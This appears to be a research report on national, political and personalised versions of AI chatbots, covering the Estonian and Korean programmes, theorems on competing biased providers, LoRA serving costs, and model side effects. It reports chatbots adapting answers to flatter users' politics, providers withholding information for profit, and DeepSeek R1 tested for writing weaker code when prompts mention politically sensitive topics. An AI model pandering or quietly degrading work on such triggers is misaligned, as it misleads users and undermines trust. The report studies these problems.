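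Ivo Visak, who runs the AI Leap Foundation, defended the project on grounds of sovereignty in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. He told Thian in an interview that if Estonians did not steer AI in schools themselves, the market and private companies would. One of his examples was a chatbot that tells a distressed teenager to call 911, which is no use in Estonia, where the emergency number is 112.

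Estonia's version of ChatGPT changes values in a sense, because people can disagree about whether a chatbot should make a teenager work for an answer. But that disagreement is about teaching, and a parent in Brazil or Canada could easily agree with Estonia. Nobody has reported that the app answers political questions differently from the ordinary ChatGPT, so it poses much less risk to OpenAI's reputation than a version that favoured a ruling family.

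The programme's pilot year has a budget of €4 million, half from the ministry and half from private partners. That is about €160 for each of the roughly 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, although it pays for teacher training and research as well as the app. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated their accounts and just under half of those were using the app each week, or fewer than one in five of the students who could have used it.

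Early testers liked being asked questions, but later feedback was less positive. In a first-year survey, 182 respondents gave the app an average of 3.07 out of 5, according to Park Junghwan's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education. The app's net promoter score was −27.5, meaning many more people would discourage a friend from using it than would recommend it.

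These figures don't show that the app is bad for learning, which a trial is now testing. A tutor that refuses to write students' essays will be less popular than one that writes them. But the low ratings do illustrate why a government might have to pay for a version like this. If the ministry is right, students benefit from an app that many of them would not have chosen and that a lab following consumer demand would never have made.

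Most of OpenAI's other country deals aim to get people to use its ordinary product. In *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries*, OpenAI (2026) reported that more than 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan had completed training to use AI. In Chile, the company's partner is the science ministry, which will explore using AI for its own paperwork. Constantin points out that the November 2026 memorandum between the two is not binding and commits neither side to invest or buy anything. A joint team will settle the details.

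The same Chilean ministry also backs Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America. Marcasur's *Costa Rica and Chile Establish AI Cooperation Under Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) reports that Costa Rica has joined the project. A government can encourage its officials to use ChatGPT for paperwork and support a regional model for cultural reasons, without asking OpenAI to change anything.

### Paying for a rival

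South Korea has gone further than most countries in using public money to create an alternative. In July 2026 its science ministry invited bids to run a free, unlimited chatbot for everyone in the country until 2030. At least half of the service must use domestic models, according to *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026). That appears to leave room for foreign models in the rest. The ministry planned a test version for September and a full launch by the end of the year.

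The chatbot will have to win people over from ChatGPT. About half of South Korea's 51 million people used a generative AI app in February 2026, and nearly 23 million used ChatGPT, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026). That means about nine in ten of the country's AI users used ChatGPT. ChatGPT also has a free tier, so price alone will not persuade many of them to switch.

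The Korean service may have a better chance with its second part, an agent that finds the benefits a person is entitled to and applies for them. A foreign chatbot could do this only as well as the Korean government allowed. If people who use the agent to claim housing benefit also ask it about history, the domestic models will get an audience they could not have attracted by themselves.

Other countries have spent much less. Ting told Gordon that Votee trained its Cantonese model for around $250,000. He argued that governments are the most likely buyers of sovereign models and do not need the most powerful ones. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, is building Sahabat AI, a model for Indonesian languages. In September 2026, Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic model that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built for it.

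The Saudi example shows that a national model can be far from homemade. Developers can also start from an open-weight model and add local text and post-training. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. This approach is cheap, and the original developer cannot switch off a copy that somebody else is running. But the country still depends on foreign developers for the next generation of the model, and the local version may retain values that post-training did not remove. A later section discusses testing whether such models reflect local values.

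The obvious objection to domestic models is that they are worse and few people use them. Even sympathetic experts accept that they are worse. The Estonian researchers who warned of value drift also listed the risk that an app built on Estonia's own skills and infrastructure would be lower in quality and security than one on a foreign cloud. If officials and citizens don't use the national model, the government has paid for something with only symbolic value.

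Supporters reply that a domestic model can be useful even if it is second best, because it gives the government bargaining power. In a hypothetical example, a ministry values a lab's ordinary model at $30 million a year and a version with local values at $40 million. It also has a domestic model whose value to the ministry exceeds its cost by $5 million. The lab can charge up to $25 million for the ordinary model or $35 million for the local version before the ministry prefers the domestic one.

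Now the domestic model improves and its net value rises to $12 million. The most the lab can charge falls to $18 million for the ordinary model and $28 million for the local version. The ministry saves up to $7 million without using the domestic model. But the gap between the two prices is still $10 million, so the lab will make the local version only if it costs less than that, including any damage to its sales elsewhere. A better domestic model therefore lowers the price the government pays, but doesn't necessarily lead the lab to offer a version with different values.

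The result changes if the lab cannot cut its price, perhaps because every other government would demand the same discount. If it charges everyone $20 million, the ordinary model leaves the ministry $10 million better off, which is more than the weak domestic model provides but less than the improved one does. To keep the contract once the domestic model improves, the lab has to offer something other than a lower price, and a local version is one of its few options. Labs that sell at standard prices should therefore face more pressure to adapt their models' values as domestic models get better.

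This bargaining works best for the state's own purchases. A minister can order a department to switch to a domestic model, but 23 million South Koreans chose ChatGPT themselves and would notice losing it. A government that threatened to block ChatGPT over its values would need a domestic chatbot that people were already willing to use.

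## The case for fitting models to people instead of countries

A lab that makes a national version has to pick one set of values for people who disagree with one another. Suppose two countries are the same size, and 60% of people in one answer yes to a moral question, compared with 40% in the other. A global model that takes either side suits half of all users. Two national versions, each taking its own majority's side, suit 60%. A model that adapts to each user can suit everyone, so national versions deliver only 10 of the possible 50 percentage points of improvement.

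If the shares were 90% and 10%, national versions would deliver 40 of the 50 points, and the lab would gain little more by fitting models to individuals. The argument for fitting models to people is therefore stronger on questions that divide people within most countries than on questions where whole countries lean one way.

Personalisation also doesn't require a separate version for each country. A user can type her preferences into a settings page, or the chatbot can remember them from earlier conversations. But the lab can't test every combination of preferences users might set.

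### What Altman and OpenAI propose

Sam Altman is the best-known supporter of this view. At Davos in January 2024 he predicted "quite a lot of individual customization", according to Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (2024). Asked whether OpenAI's products might answer differently in different countries, he said answers would differ "for users with different values" and the countries issue was "somewhat less important".

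Altman wanted limits on the customisation. He said OpenAI would refuse a country that wanted all gay people killed on sight, but he expected to tolerate some uses that he disagreed with but another culture accepted. He said in Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* (2024) that the company would stay out of a market only in extreme cases. He left open who should set the limits and defaults and how they should vary by country, calling this "a big societal question" (World Economic Forum, 2024).

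He later suggested that an AI could talk to each person for a couple of hours about their values and then work out what to do, though it couldn't please everybody (Fortune, 2024). This could set the limits that apply to everyone, which personal settings can't do.

OpenAI adopted this idea as company policy in *The power of personalized AI* (2025). One user's ChatGPT may respond very differently from another's, "very much by design", as long as both stay within the company's usage policies.

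By 2026 Altman had concluded that few people would choose their own settings. "Almost no one wants to go set sliders", he said in an interview summarised in The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week*. If he is right, the chatbot will have to infer what most users want, and it may infer their politics as well as their sense of humour.

### One user and several biased providers

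Customisation is of little use if the lab's own interests distort the answers. Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel and their co-authors, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania, have worked out when competition between labs would prevent this. They started with a single user in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, which first appeared in 2025.

The main example is a doctor who asks AI models which drug to prescribe. Each drug company offers a model and wants the patient to get better, but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose there are two drugs, the patient's benefit is *v*, and a company earns an extra 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its drug. That company gets *v* + 0.2 and the other gets *v*, so their average payoff is *v* + 0.1 whichever drug she picks. The average differs from the patient's benefit only by a constant, even though neither company shares the doctor's goal.

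The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes close to the user's own, for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*:

|w1P1(a, y) + … + wkPk(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here P1 to Pk are the providers' payoffs and *u* is the user's. The weights *w* are nonnegative and add up to 1, *c* is a constant, and ε is the largest error. Geometrically, the user's interests lie in or very near the span of the providers' interests.

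Each provider first commits to a policy, which fixes how its model will reply at any point in any conversation. The user then learns how the models behave and makes the best use of them. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no provider can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose one provider switched to the policy that a perfectly aligned provider would use. The user could then do as well as she would with an aligned model.
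2. In equilibrium no provider gains from that switch, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise either.
3. That average tracks the user's payoff to within ε, so she can't gain more than 2ε from the switch.
4. She was therefore already within 2ε of what an aligned model would give her.

The second step works only if the user ends up acting the same way whichever provider switches. This holds when an aligned model could teach her the best action. Collina and her co-authors drop this requirement when the user tries every model and then settles on one.

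### Many users, with one policy or one each

The follow-up paper, Collina, Goel and colleagues' *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), models many users who want different things. A provider can commit to a separate policy for each user in the personalised game, but needs one policy for everybody in the anonymous game, as with an open-weight model. The paper compares each user's result with a benchmark, Bi, the most that user *i* could get from a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what all the providers know.

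They use two conditions. *Weak market alignment* has two parts:

Pj ≈ λj1gj1 + … + λjngjn + constant (error at most εP)

ui ≈ w1ig1i + … + wkigki + constant (error at most εU)

*Strong market alignment* has one:

Pj ≈ λj1u1 + … + λjnun + constant (error at most ε)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pj | payoff of provider *j* |
| ui | payoff of user *i*, which depends only on her own action and the state of the world |
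| gji | the part of provider *j*'s payoff that depends on what user *i* does |
| λji | weight that provider *j* gives to user *i*, never negative |
| wji | how far provider *j*'s goals for user *i* count towards her own interests, never negative |

Only some of the providers in the market need to meet either condition. Under the weak condition, each of these providers has a payoff that splits into a separate piece for each user, and each user's interests are a mix of the pieces that concern her. No provider has to want what is good for anyone. Under the strong condition, each of these providers must gain when its users do better, though it may favour some users over others, and every user must matter to at least one of these providers.

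| Theorem | Policy | Condition | Result for user *i* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | one per user | weak | at least Bi − 2εU − 2εPμi in every equilibrium |
| 4.1 | one for all | weak | almost nothing in some equilibria, even when Bi is high |
| 4.4 | one for all | strong | at least Bi′ − δi in every equilibrium |

In Theorem 3.1, μi is the sum of wji/λji over the providers whose goals count towards the user's interests. The proof repeats the one-user argument for each user, which works because a provider can improve its offer to one user without changing what anyone else gets.

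An invented example, based on the proof of Theorem 4.1, shows what goes wrong when it can't. Ana and Ben each need health insurance. Out of 20 plans, the same one is right for both of them, and two AI companies, Alder and Birch, know which one it is. The right plan is worth 1 to a user, a wrong plan is worth 0, and keeping the old plan is worth 0.1. A random guess is worth 0.05 on average, so without advice Ana and Ben both keep their old plans.

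Alder earns 1 point if Ana finds the right plan and 2 points if Ben stays with his old insurer, because that insurer pays for it. Birch earns 1 point if Ben finds the right plan and 2 points if Ana stays with her old insurer.

If each company has to tell everyone the same thing, both can stay silent and earn 2 points each. Alder would gain 1 point on Ana by naming the plan but lose 2 on Ben, and Birch faces the same trade-off with Ana and Ben swapped. Ana and Ben then get 0.1 each, when they could have had 1.

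If the companies can talk to each user separately, their payoffs are as follows, with Alder's first:

| | Birch tells nobody | Birch tells Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tells nobody** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder tells Ana** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alder earns one more point by telling Ana, whatever Birch does, and Birch earns one more by telling Ben. Both users get the right plan, and each company ends up with 1 point instead of 2.

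Theorem 4.1 shows only that the single policy can fail. Both companies telling everyone is also an equilibrium, because neither can gain by going silent alone.

Alder fails the strong condition because it profits when Ben does badly. A lab that earns its money from subscriptions probably comes closer to meeting that condition than one that sells ads, since advertisers pay for what users do, whether or not it helps the users.

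When providers do meet the strong condition, one policy can recover most of the benefit of personalisation. In the proof of Theorem 4.4, a provider uses the first message to ask what kind of user it is dealing with, then follows the best policy for that kind. The user has no reason to lie. She loses one round of conversation, so her benchmark Bi′ is the best she could get with one round fewer. The further loss δi is the smallest value, among providers that give her some weight, of:

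Δj × (sum of λ for the other users) / λji + 2ε/λji

Δj is the most any user could gain by using provider *j*'s best full-length policy instead of the best shared policy that is one round shorter. It is often small in long conversations, and the result is then close to a global model that each user can adjust.

Collina and colleagues also consider a new user whose interests break the conditions. Existing users keep their guarantee if the provider has a separate policy for each user, but they can lose it if everyone shares one policy. In their example, a provider tells its only user the truth until a second user arrives. The provider would rather keep the second user ignorant, so it stops telling either of them, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. A lab with only one model would have a similar incentive to tell all its users less if it entered a country where it profits from saying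 less.

### The parallel with personal prices

Collina and colleagues compare their result with a 1988 result about prices by the economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives. In a textbook version, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street, customers live evenly along it, and walking the whole street costs a customer $4. If each shop sets one price, both charge $4 above cost. If they can quote each customer a personal price, the farther shop offers to sell at cost, and the nearer one can add only what the customer saves by walking less, so its markup averages $2.

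Each shop is better off with personal prices whatever the other does, but when both use them, both earn less than if neither did. Alder and Birch are in the same position, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. A shop with only one price can't lower it for distant customers without lowering it for everyone, just as Alder, with only one policy, can't inform Ana without informing Ben.

Without a rival, personal prices have the opposite effect, because a lone shop can charge each customer the most she is willing to pay. Earlier research that Collina and colleagues cite found that a single provider of information can similarly exploit each person separately if it can speak to each of them privately. Personalisation thus helps users only where labs really compete for them. ChatGPT's lead in South Korea suggests that this competition can be weak, though many of its users there may also use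 a rival.

### A test on American opinions

Collina and colleagues used OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions answered by both people and language models, to test whether real opinions fit the two conditions. They treated each demographic group as a user and each model as a provider. A group's payoff from an answer was the share of its members who had chosen it.

A weighted mix of models matched the groups better than the best single model or a plain average did, and adding more models improved the match. Errors were 30–40% larger under the strong condition than under the weak one, though the two errors come from fitting different quantities. Among political groups, very conservative Americans were the hardest to match.

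A single policy also needs each group to get enough weight from at least one provider. With one model, the factor that multiplies the error for the worst-covered group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model. Adding one or two models cut that factor by orders of magnitude.

So the models' opinions were varied enough that combining them came fairly close to the opinions of most American groups. But the models weren't competing for users, so the test can't confirm that competition produces the promised result. The test also treats the answer a group already favours as the one that serves it best.

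### Judging, switching and choosing

The theorems assume that a user knows how each model behaves and picks the best one for her. But a user who rarely checks a model's answers will struggle to tell whether it is good or just pleasant. Personalisation makes this harder, because she can't easily find out what the same model tells other people. The US Federal Trade Commission has claimed that consumers accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time, a figure The New Republic traced to a Forbes article about Anthropic's research on its own users. Even if the figure is accurate, many of those answers may not have been worth checking.

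The user also has to be able to leave. Kantrowitz (2025), in *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, describes memory as OpenAI's real moat, since people who have given a chatbot years of history and decisions will find it hard to start again elsewhere. Memory lets a lab fit its model to a user, but it also weakens the competition that is supposed to make the lab serve her. A rule letting users take their history to a rival would help.

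Providers have to stick to their policies. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's manner with an update that Altman called "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Fortune), then withdrew it within days. Altman later said that one researcher's small tweak could change how ChatGPT talks to everybody, and called this an enormous amount of power (The Post Millennial). In August, OpenAI brought back an older model, GPT-4o, after users complained that GPT-5 was colder (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Users can evidently push back against a change in tone, but they would be much slower to notice a change in how a model describes a border dispute.

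The most doubtful assumption is that what a user chooses is good for her. Flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, as Fortune points out in its account of the April update. Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research suggesting that people prefer chatbots that share their politics, even though these chatbots leave them less informed. If users choose models that agree with them, competition will produce such models. The theorems will still hold, but the payoff will have little to do with how well informed users are.

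### AI pandering

In *AI Pandering*, an audit from March 2026, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues measured how far ChatGPT-4o and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, already adapt to a user's politics without being asked. They had a DeepSeek model play five American characters, from the far left to the populist right, who argued with the chatbots about immigration, elections and vaccines but never stated their ideology. The model played each character in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic tone, and the researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times.

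The chatbots moved towards endorsing the character's starting view in 60–90% of conversations, according to the abstract of *AI Pandering*. They also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives. Grok recommended Fox News to a wider range of characters than ChatGPT did, but it also adjusted its list to the user.

Agreement is an ambiguous measure here. One conservative character argued that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act, and a liberal one argued that American elections are overwhelmingly secure. A chatbot can agree with both without contradicting itself.

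The factual questions at the end of each conversation are more informative. The chatbots adapted their answers most where a vague answer was easiest to defend. ChatGPT gave a clear no to over 85% of centrist and liberal characters who asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in 2020, but to only about 60–70% of those on the far right. Grok did so for about 75% of liberals and 65% of the far right. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no practically every time, whoever asked. Neither chatbot changed its account of global warming much.

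Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper limit, because real users express their politics less clearly than the characters did. They also examined 7,674 real political conversations with older ChatGPT models, excluding those where the user asked for a particular viewpoint. They scored each side's wording from −1 (liberal terms such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (conservative terms such as "illegal immigrant"). A one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in the same direction in ChatGPT's. Some of that may be ordinary politeness, since people in conversation tend to use the same words.

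ChatGPT-4o was already an old model by then, but other models behave the same way. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found that six leading models adapt their answers on political tests to the person who seems to be asking. Researchers at Brazil's State University of Campinas found that models tend to mirror a user's political views when told what they are (La Banca, 2026).

By contrast, a Financial Times analysis by John Burn-Murdoch compared the main chatbots with tens of thousands of real survey responses and found that they all nudge users towards more moderate views, according to Hvylya. Both findings could be right if a chatbot flatters a hardliner but still recommends a milder position than hers.

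Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should stay objective unless the user asks it not to, and the characters in the audit never did. A lab that infers users' preferences because nobody wants to set them with sliders will find it hard to follow that rule. One remedy is to start with a fairly generic answer and let the user steer from there, as a researcher named Cen proposed after a study of 16 million chatbot answers about elections (Fortune, 2025).

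### Models for one political camp

A company can also fit a model to a political camp, which may cross borders. Gab, a conservative social network, offers a chatbot called Arya, and Donald Trump's Truth Social has Truth Search. Musk sells Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Buyers at least know what slant they are getting, unlike users of a chatbot that guesses their politics.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested these three chatbots and four mainstream ones on two political quizzes. Arya scored at the far-right end of one quiz and was the most conservative of the seven on the other. It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. When asked each question three times, it answered 42.5% of them inconsistently, and it sometimes jumbled its words. Truth Search cited conservative outlets but still scored as left-leaning, probably because it runs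 on the AI search engine Perplexity. Grok scored further right on one quiz than it had in earlier tests, but the other quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal".

Building a model that shares a political camp's views is harder than advertising one. In a 2026 Washington Post test, Grok and Arya both leaned left more often than not (The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*). Quiz results need some caution, because the models may be adapting their answers to someone who appears to be a researcher.

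Brookings opposes building conservative alternatives, arguing that they will further divide a polarised public. It also opposes political pressure for "neutrality", such as the Trump administration's order limiting federal purchases to models it considers ideologically neutral. It prefers firmer safeguards, more varied human raters and a shared industry standard for measuring bias.

The theory from Collina and colleagues suggests a more favourable view of camp models, since a wider range of biased providers makes it easier to cover every user's interests. But that benefit depends on users comparing how well models serve them. A company that sells a model on political loyalty gives its customers a reason not to compare, so Brookings' worry seems better founded for the people most likely to buy such a model.

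### Why personal settings don't satisfy a state

In both of Collina's games, a user's payoff depends only on her own actions. A government cares about what everyone reads, so the theorems don't apply to it. It can also block a rival, which removes the competition the theorems rely on.

The first section described a country that bans the promotion of homosexuality. Suppose 70% of its people would choose the official view and 30% would choose a full discussion. A well-personalised chatbot would give both groups what they want. The minister would object to the answers the 30% get, and would object to more answers as the chatbot got better at working out who wanted a full discussion.

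The lab can apply the ban to everyone in the country and let users adjust the rest, such as tone, detail and opinions on subjects the law allows. This fits Altman's 2024 remark that limits might depend on the country. But the lab still has to make and test a local version wherever a government insists on one, so personalisation only removes the need for versions that suit national tastes.

Personal settings also make compliance with a ban harder to check. An inspector who opens a new account sees the default answers and learns little about what a citizen with two years of chat history receives. A government that wants the same limits for everyone is therefore likely to demand controls that no user can switch off, such as an output filter or a system-level rule.

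## What a separate version costs

A lab can give one country different answers by writing a page of instructions or, at the other extreme, by training another model. The profit condition in the first section divides the cost into a fixed part, kF, which the lab pays again with every release, and a running part, sQ, which grows with use. The method with the lowest fixed cost doesn't always have the lowest running cost.

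### Instructions and filters

Someone who knows a country well could draft a system prompt for it in an afternoon. The lab would pay for the model to process that prompt with every message. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which average about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, or $0.40 per million if the tokens are *cached*, meaning the servers have processed them recently and can reuse them. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2, or $0.10 cached. Everybody in a country would get the same national prompt, so the servers could reuse nearly all of it.

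If the prompt is 1,000 tokens long and a user sends 1,000 messages a year, the model processes a million extra tokens for that user, at a retail price of 40 cents on Astra or 10 cents on Sol. The lab's own cost is presumably lower, but even a few dimes matter if the average user brings in only a few dollars.

Prompts have become a better substitute for training. OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service for developers in May 2026. The software company Tessl quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats. But keeping to a format is easier than keeping to a political position through a long argument with a user, and a determined user may still get the global model's answer.

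An output filter can cost even less to run. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, costs as little as $0.05 per million input tokens, so reading 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about 2.5 cents. The filter's mistakes are likely to cost more than its computing. If one answer in 1,000 breaks a country's law, and the filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 1% of lawful answers, then out of a million answers it blocks 950 unlawful ones and 9,990 lawful ones. More than nine in ten of the blocked answers are lawful, and some of the users who asked for them will try another chatbot.

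### How an adapter works

The commonest kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables called matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. If the lists are 8,192 numbers long, a matrix W holds 8,192 × 8,192 weights, or 67.1 million. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

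W′ = W + BA

A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, so it squeezes a list of 8,192 numbers down to 16. B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns and expands those 16 numbers back to 8,192. Together they hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 trained numbers, or 0.39% of the number in W. The 16 is the adapter's *rank*, the number of separate directions in which it can push the model. It is also the median rank of 7,051 public adapters examined in Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*

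Hu and colleagues' *LoRA* (2021) reported that its method cut the number of weights trained in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by up to 10,000 times and cut the memory needed for training to a third.

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, suggests that so few numbers can change a model's behaviour substantially because some kinds of training supply little information. In reinforcement learning, the lab scores a whole answer, which gives the model roughly one bit of information about whether the answer was good or bad. A run with 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits. For a model with 8 billion weights, the smallest possible adapter, at rank 1, has 3 million numbers in which to store them. In Thinking Machines' experiments, reinforcement learning worked as well with adapters of that size as with full fine-tuning.

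When the lab applied adapters to all the model's layers, they also matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of example answers. They fell behind when the examples held more information than the adapter could store. These experiments covered mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, so they don't prove that an adapter can carry a country's values. But people's judgements of which answer is better also supply only about one bit each, so a lab would need a great many of them to fill an adapter.

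Adapting a model to a language may take more capacity than adapting it to a set of values. A source at OpenAI told Albergotti that subtle tweaks can tune a model to a local dialect by making better use of samples already in its training text. That works if the training text includes a lot of the dialect. If it includes very little, the lab has to teach the language from new text, which is closer to the kind of training where adapters do worse.

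### Many versions on one server

A lab can run an adapter in two ways. It can add BA to W in advance, which produces a model that runs at the ordinary speed, but then every version needs a full copy of the weights. Or it can keep one shared copy of W and compute each user's BA separately. Users in Estonia and Chile can then share a server, and even the same batch of requests, but every token takes some extra arithmetic.

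Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, measured both on a single A100, a chip for running AI models. They used Llama-7B, a small model even then, with rank-8 adapters:

| Versions on the chip | Shared weights, requests per second | Separate full copies, requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 7.99 | out of memory |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | out of memory |

Going from 5 versions to 2,000 reduced the server's speed by about 5%. The server kept all the adapters in its main memory and copied onto the chip only the ones the current batch needed, so most of the 2,000 were idle at any moment.

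These figures compare a few adapters with many, so they don't show how much slower a model runs with an adapter than without one. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) describes a method that runs the adapter's arithmetic alongside the main model's. On average, it removed 31.1% of the extra time that adapters cause and improved writing speed by 8.3%. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that adapters had been taking up about a quarter of the writing time. This is a rough estimate for short texts, and the share falls as conversations get longer.

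Memory can limit a chip's speed more than arithmetic does. *LoRAForge* (Li and Voigt, 2026) ran two small models with 85 adapters between them on one chip. When the chip had enough memory to hold every adapter at once, it produced 1.53 times as much text per second, because it no longer had to keep fetching them. The paper also shrank the adapters to about 7.7% of their original size, which lowered average scores on their tasks by at most 1.2 points out of 100. An average can hide a much larger drop in one version, which would be a problem if that version belonged to a government.

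Larger models make the memory problem worse. Many of them are *mixtures of experts*, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) points out that an adapter for such a model needs a part for every expert, which leaves room for far fewer adapters on a chip.

The best serving system is hard to identify. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 and found that 27 papers compared their speed results with those of a system called vLLM, but used that name for at least five different set-ups. The reported gains, which range from a few percent to 57.9 times, therefore can't be ranked. The typical experiment used 20 adapters, which is close to what a lab with national versions would need.

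A lab with national versions has an easier job than most of these systems were built for, because it knows where its users are. Fifty million people in one country would keep many servers busy, so the lab could merge the adapter into the weights on those servers without losing speed. Sharing servers matters for small countries, whose users couldn't fill one by themselves. On shared servers, the lab also loses some of the benefit of caching, because a server that has processed text under one adapter generally can't reuse that work under another.

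Customers have paid more than these measurements suggest. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens for the ordinary GPT-4.1, but $3 and $12 for a version the customer has fine-tuned, which is 50% more. The extra charge may cover idle capacity and profit as well as slower serving. If a government also wants its data processed locally, OpenAI adds 10% to the price of its newer models.

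### Training is the cheap part

OpenAI charges its remaining fine-tuning customers $25 per million tokens to train GPT-4.1, so a run on 50 million tokens costs $1,250. Open-weight models are cheaper to train. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists the rates for Tinker, a training service run by Thinking Machines. Since a price rise in July 2026, the same 50 million tokens cost $22 for a model with 8 billion weights and $330 for one with 397 billion. Huynh puts the cost of training the smaller model at under $5 on a chip rented from Beam, but he works for Beam, which competes with Tinker for customers.

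Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to write answers before anyone can score them. OpenAI charged $100 an hour for it on o4-mini, according to the company's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*. At that rate, a week of continuous training would have cost only $16,800.

Training a separate model from scratch costs far more. Thinking Machines estimates that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. At Tinker's rate of $6.60 per million tokens for the 397-billion-weight model, 20 trillion tokens would cost $132 million. A lab wouldn't pay retail, and an adapter's price is only a loose guide to the cost of training every weight, but the gap between $330 and $132 million is too wide for either caveat to matter. That gap explains why labs avoid forking early. The $250,000 Cantonese model mentioned earlier shows that a national model can be far cheaper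 if it isn't expected to match the best models.

Most of the money for a tuned version goes to people. The usual way to teach a model local preferences is to show local judges two answers to the same question and train the model towards the one they prefer. The lab has to find judges who represent the country, which is difficult when they disagree, and write instructions that don't steer them towards an answer. It also needs lawyers to say what the country forbids, and historians and native speakers to catch mistakes that nobody at the lab would notice.

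The budget below shows how a single release might cost about $3 million. Only the price of a training run comes from a source.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 runs, including failures, at $330 | $33,000 |
| Preference data | 120,000 judgements of 5 minutes at $40 an hour | $400,000 |
| Local experts | 15 people for three months at $10,000 a month | $450,000 |
| Engineers and researchers | 6 people for three months at $60,000 a month | $1,080,000 |
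| Safety and quality tests | outside testers and staff time | $1,000,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,963,000** |

Training is about 1% of this total. If the lab's best model cost ten times as much to train as the one on Tinker, the share would be only about 10%.

Testing a local version is expensive because the lab has to check both that it does what the government or the users wanted and that it hasn't got worse at something else. The lab has to repeat its ordinary safety tests in the local language, since a model that refuses to help with a weapon in English may not refuse in Tagalog. In China, the model would also have to meet test thresholds that the state sets.

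### Every release starts the work again

An adapter fits the model it was trained on, and labs replace their models quickly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a notice period of at least six months before the company retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants. The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 shuts down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. A customer's fine-tuned model shuts down when its base model does. OpenAI scheduled the tuned versions of o4-mini, for which it had charged $100 an hour, to shut down in October 2026.

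A lab that makes its own local versions could keep an old model running for one country, but users there would notice. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's price list included GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models alongside September's GPT-6 Astra. A national version that skipped every second release would be behind the global one for much of the year.

The second round should cost less than the first. Local people's judgements of old answers can help train the next model, and the legal research stays valid until the law changes. The engineers' knowledge of the old model's quirks is less likely to carry over. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes such learning in a theoretical model of a company that adapts a developer's AI for its own users. The company gets better at adapting that developer's models with experience, but loses at least part of this advantage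 if it switches to a rival.

This has an upside for the lab that the profit condition can easily leave out. A ministry or bank that has spent two years fitting its services to one lab's models is harder for a competitor to win over. In Xu and colleagues' model, a developer may even charge a low fee at first so that its customer adapts more and becomes reluctant to leave. Some of the return on a local version could therefore come years later, from contracts that the lab would otherwise have lost.

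Users of open-weight models don't have to retrain their version each time a provider retires the model it was built on. Tinker retired all of its launch models within about eight months, but customers could take their adapters and run them elsewhere. The version they keep, however, remains only as capable as it was when they trained it.

### Side effects

Political training may change a model's other behaviour, and the best-known sign of this involves computer code. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model R1 in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether R1 wrote worse code when its instructions mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

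CrowdStrike, an American security company, combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Taiwan. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike sent each combination to R1 five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another AI model graded the security of the code. In a sample of 85, it agreed with a human grader 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

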